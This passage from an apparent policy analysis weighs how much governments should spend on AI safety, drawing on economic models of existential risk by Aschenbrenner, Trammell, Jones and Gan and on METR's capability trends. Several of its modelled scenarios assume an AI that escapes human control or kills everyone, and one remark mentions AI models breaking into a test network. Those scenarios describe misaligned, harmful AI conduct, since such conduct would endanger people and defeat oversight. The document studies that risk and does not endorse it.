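Majumdar and Chavan also let the defender choose between finding weaknesses before an attack and making repairs after one. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten the time an attacker controls the system without making a break-in less likely. For example, if a hospital suffers two break-ins a year and cuts the time to recover from 30 days to three, it loses six days a year instead of 60, but still suffers two break-ins. Faster recovery helps a lot if the harm comes from cancelled operations, but much less if the attacker copies every patient's records in the first hour. A government that paid only for faster recovery would do little about harms that are immediate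 and permanent.

### How fast safety effort has to grow

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner studied the same problem for a whole economy. His model concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly chance of catastrophe is proportional to

C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption, which stands for the scale of risky activity, and H is safety effort, which covers everything from secure laboratories to research on AI safety. The exponents are elasticities, so for small percentage changes,

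growth in risk = ε × growth in C − β × growth in H

The risk does not rise as long as

growth in H ≥ (ε/β) × growth in C

If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, safety effort must quadruple each time risky activity doubles to keep risk constant. If both double, risk rises by 41 per cent. If a government always spent the same share of the economy on safety, risk would therefore keep rising as the economy grew.

H measures the safety produced rather than the money spent. If AI makes safety researchers twice as productive, H can double on the same budget. But the same AI may speed up risky activity.

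Keeping the yearly risk constant would count as an offset, but it would not make people safe for ever. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. To have a chance of surviving indefinitely, people have to keep lowering the yearly risk towards zero.

Aschenbrenner also found cases in which no amount of safety effort is enough. Suppose, with the same values of ε and β, that the population grows by 1 per cent a year while consumption per person stays the same. Risky activity then grows by 1 per cent a year, so safety effort has to grow by 2 per cent to stop the risk rising. If almost everyone worked on safety, safety effort would grow by 1 per cent from the extra workers, and estimates that Aschenbrenner cites imply a further 0.5 to 2 per cent from their new ideas. At the low end, that is only 1.5 per cent, and the risk keeps rising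 whatever people do. These estimates describe human researchers, so they may not apply if AI does most of the research.

### Why growth might eventually reduce the risk

Aschenbrenner's main argument is optimistic. As people get richer, another holiday or a larger car adds less to their lives, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk can then rise for a time and fall later. Slowing the whole economy could prolong the dangerous period.

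The later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses a different formula, in which the risk is proportional to

A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after giving up the rest for safety. In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles, people can hold the risk constant by giving up 29 per cent of what they could consume, and they still consume 41 per cent more than before.

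In their main simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and rises for about 25 years before it falls. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would pass through the dangerous period sooner.

Part of this optimism comes from the assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be larger than α, so people can always lower the risk by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. They also assume a planner who chooses the best safety policy at every moment. A government that ignores the danger, or a company in a race, may behave very differently. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to the earlier model because it made consumption the source of the risk, and he thinks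 the growth of technology is a more plausible source. The 2024 version ties the risk to technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his criticism.

They also consider the possibility that the danger comes from developing each new technology rather than from living with it. In that case, faster progress may not reduce the total risk, because people would still take the same dangerous steps, only sooner. AI could be dangerous both to develop and to live with.

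None of this supports research grants in particular. The consumption people give up for safety can include the benefits of a technology they ban. In the model, all technology speeds up together, whereas public funders can choose to speed up protection alone.

### What nobody has measured

To apply Aschenbrenner's formula to AI, a government would need values for ε and β, and nobody has measured either. It would also need to know how much effort already goes into safety, and Aschenbrenner could not find good data on this even for the economy as a whole. He thinks ε is probably larger than β, because both the danger and the share of effort spent on safety seem to have grown over the past century. This is a rough impression from history and may not hold for AI.

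*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on one such number. In its model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and not to delay any advance by more than 12 months. At full speed, a company would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best experts at almost everything. The final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times.

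If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about three months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. Under the regulator's two promises, everything must be done within 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

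Gan proposes that the company do only safety research at first and then follow its original development schedule. In the model, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for a version of this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

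These numbers rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as in Gan's main estimate, the company could use a cheaper plan that costs customers only 4.1 per cent. A public programme could therefore do a lot of good by measuring how well safety research works, even if it paid for only a small part of that research.

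### How much it would be worth spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts from what people already pay to avoid death. American agencies value a life at about $10m when they set safety rules, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality of about 0.3 per cent.

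The main case in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1 per cent risk that AI kills everyone, which arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each full year's GDP halves the part that is still removable. Future generations count for nothing. Jones reports that the best policy would be to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. He also varies the assumptions:

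| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Even in the main case, a very large programme removes only a third of the risk.

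The spending figures are probably too high for the risks Jones assumes. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10m. The model seems to compare the full benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. On the main case's assumptions, even the first dollar spent would return only about 41 cents in benefits.

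Large spending would still make sense if the danger were greater. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, with his other assumptions unchanged, the first dollar would return about $2. It would break even at a risk of about 2.5 per cent, or less if future generations count or if protection is cheaper than Jones assumes. His finding that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is usually worthwhile, which he repeats in the published book chapter, therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk.

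Another approach is to calculate how much good a programme would have to do to pay for itself. According to the discussion website Society Speaks (2026), the report *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* is a break-even analysis of this kind that tests a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Suppose the American government spends $10bn on protective research. If each life is valued at $10m, the research pays for itself if it prevents 1,000 deaths on average. In a population of about 340 million, that means lowering each person's risk of death by about three in a million. Many people would find that plausible, but no evaluator could detect such a small change in the risk of a catastrophe.

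### Capabilities that double in months and budgets that last for years

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

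Public programmes run for much longer than 3.6 months. If the trend continued, task length would grow enormously over the life of a typical one:

| Programme | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | 2 years | About 7 | About 100-fold |
| Largest Genesis Mission project | 3 years | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
| UKRI's commitment to AI | 4 years | About 13 | About 10,000-fold |

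If a government plans a three-year project around today's AI models, the models will probably be very different by the time it finishes. Nobody knows whether capabilities will keep growing at their current pace for that long, but even much slower growth would leave the original plan out of date.

Budgets also tend to grow more slowly than their advocates hope. In 2021, an American commission on AI and national security called for non-defence spending on AI research to double every year, reaching $16bn in the 2025 fiscal year and $32bn in 2026. The government spent roughly $3.3bn in 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This is higher than the $1.5bn estimate for civilian research mainly about AI, probably because it includes more AI work within other programmes. Even the commission's plan would have doubled spending only once a year, while task length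 doubled more than three times.

Task length measures capability, not danger, so these growth rates do not show how fast protection has to grow. A model that can work on software for twice as long may be no better at designing a virus. Danger can also rise suddenly when a model passes a threshold, as may have happened when AI models first broke into the test network Zero Energy. Defenders can use models that can work for longer too, for example to translate old code into a safer language.

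The comparison does show that funders need to be able to change plans quickly. A government could approve money in advance and release it when a model passes a set test, such as breaking into a well-defended network. It could also let researchers change methods mid-grant without reapplying, and it could pay for access to the newest models instead of tying a project to one of them. Staff and legal agreements would have to be ready beforehand to avoid a delay like the one that held up the centre for former Soviet weapons scientists.
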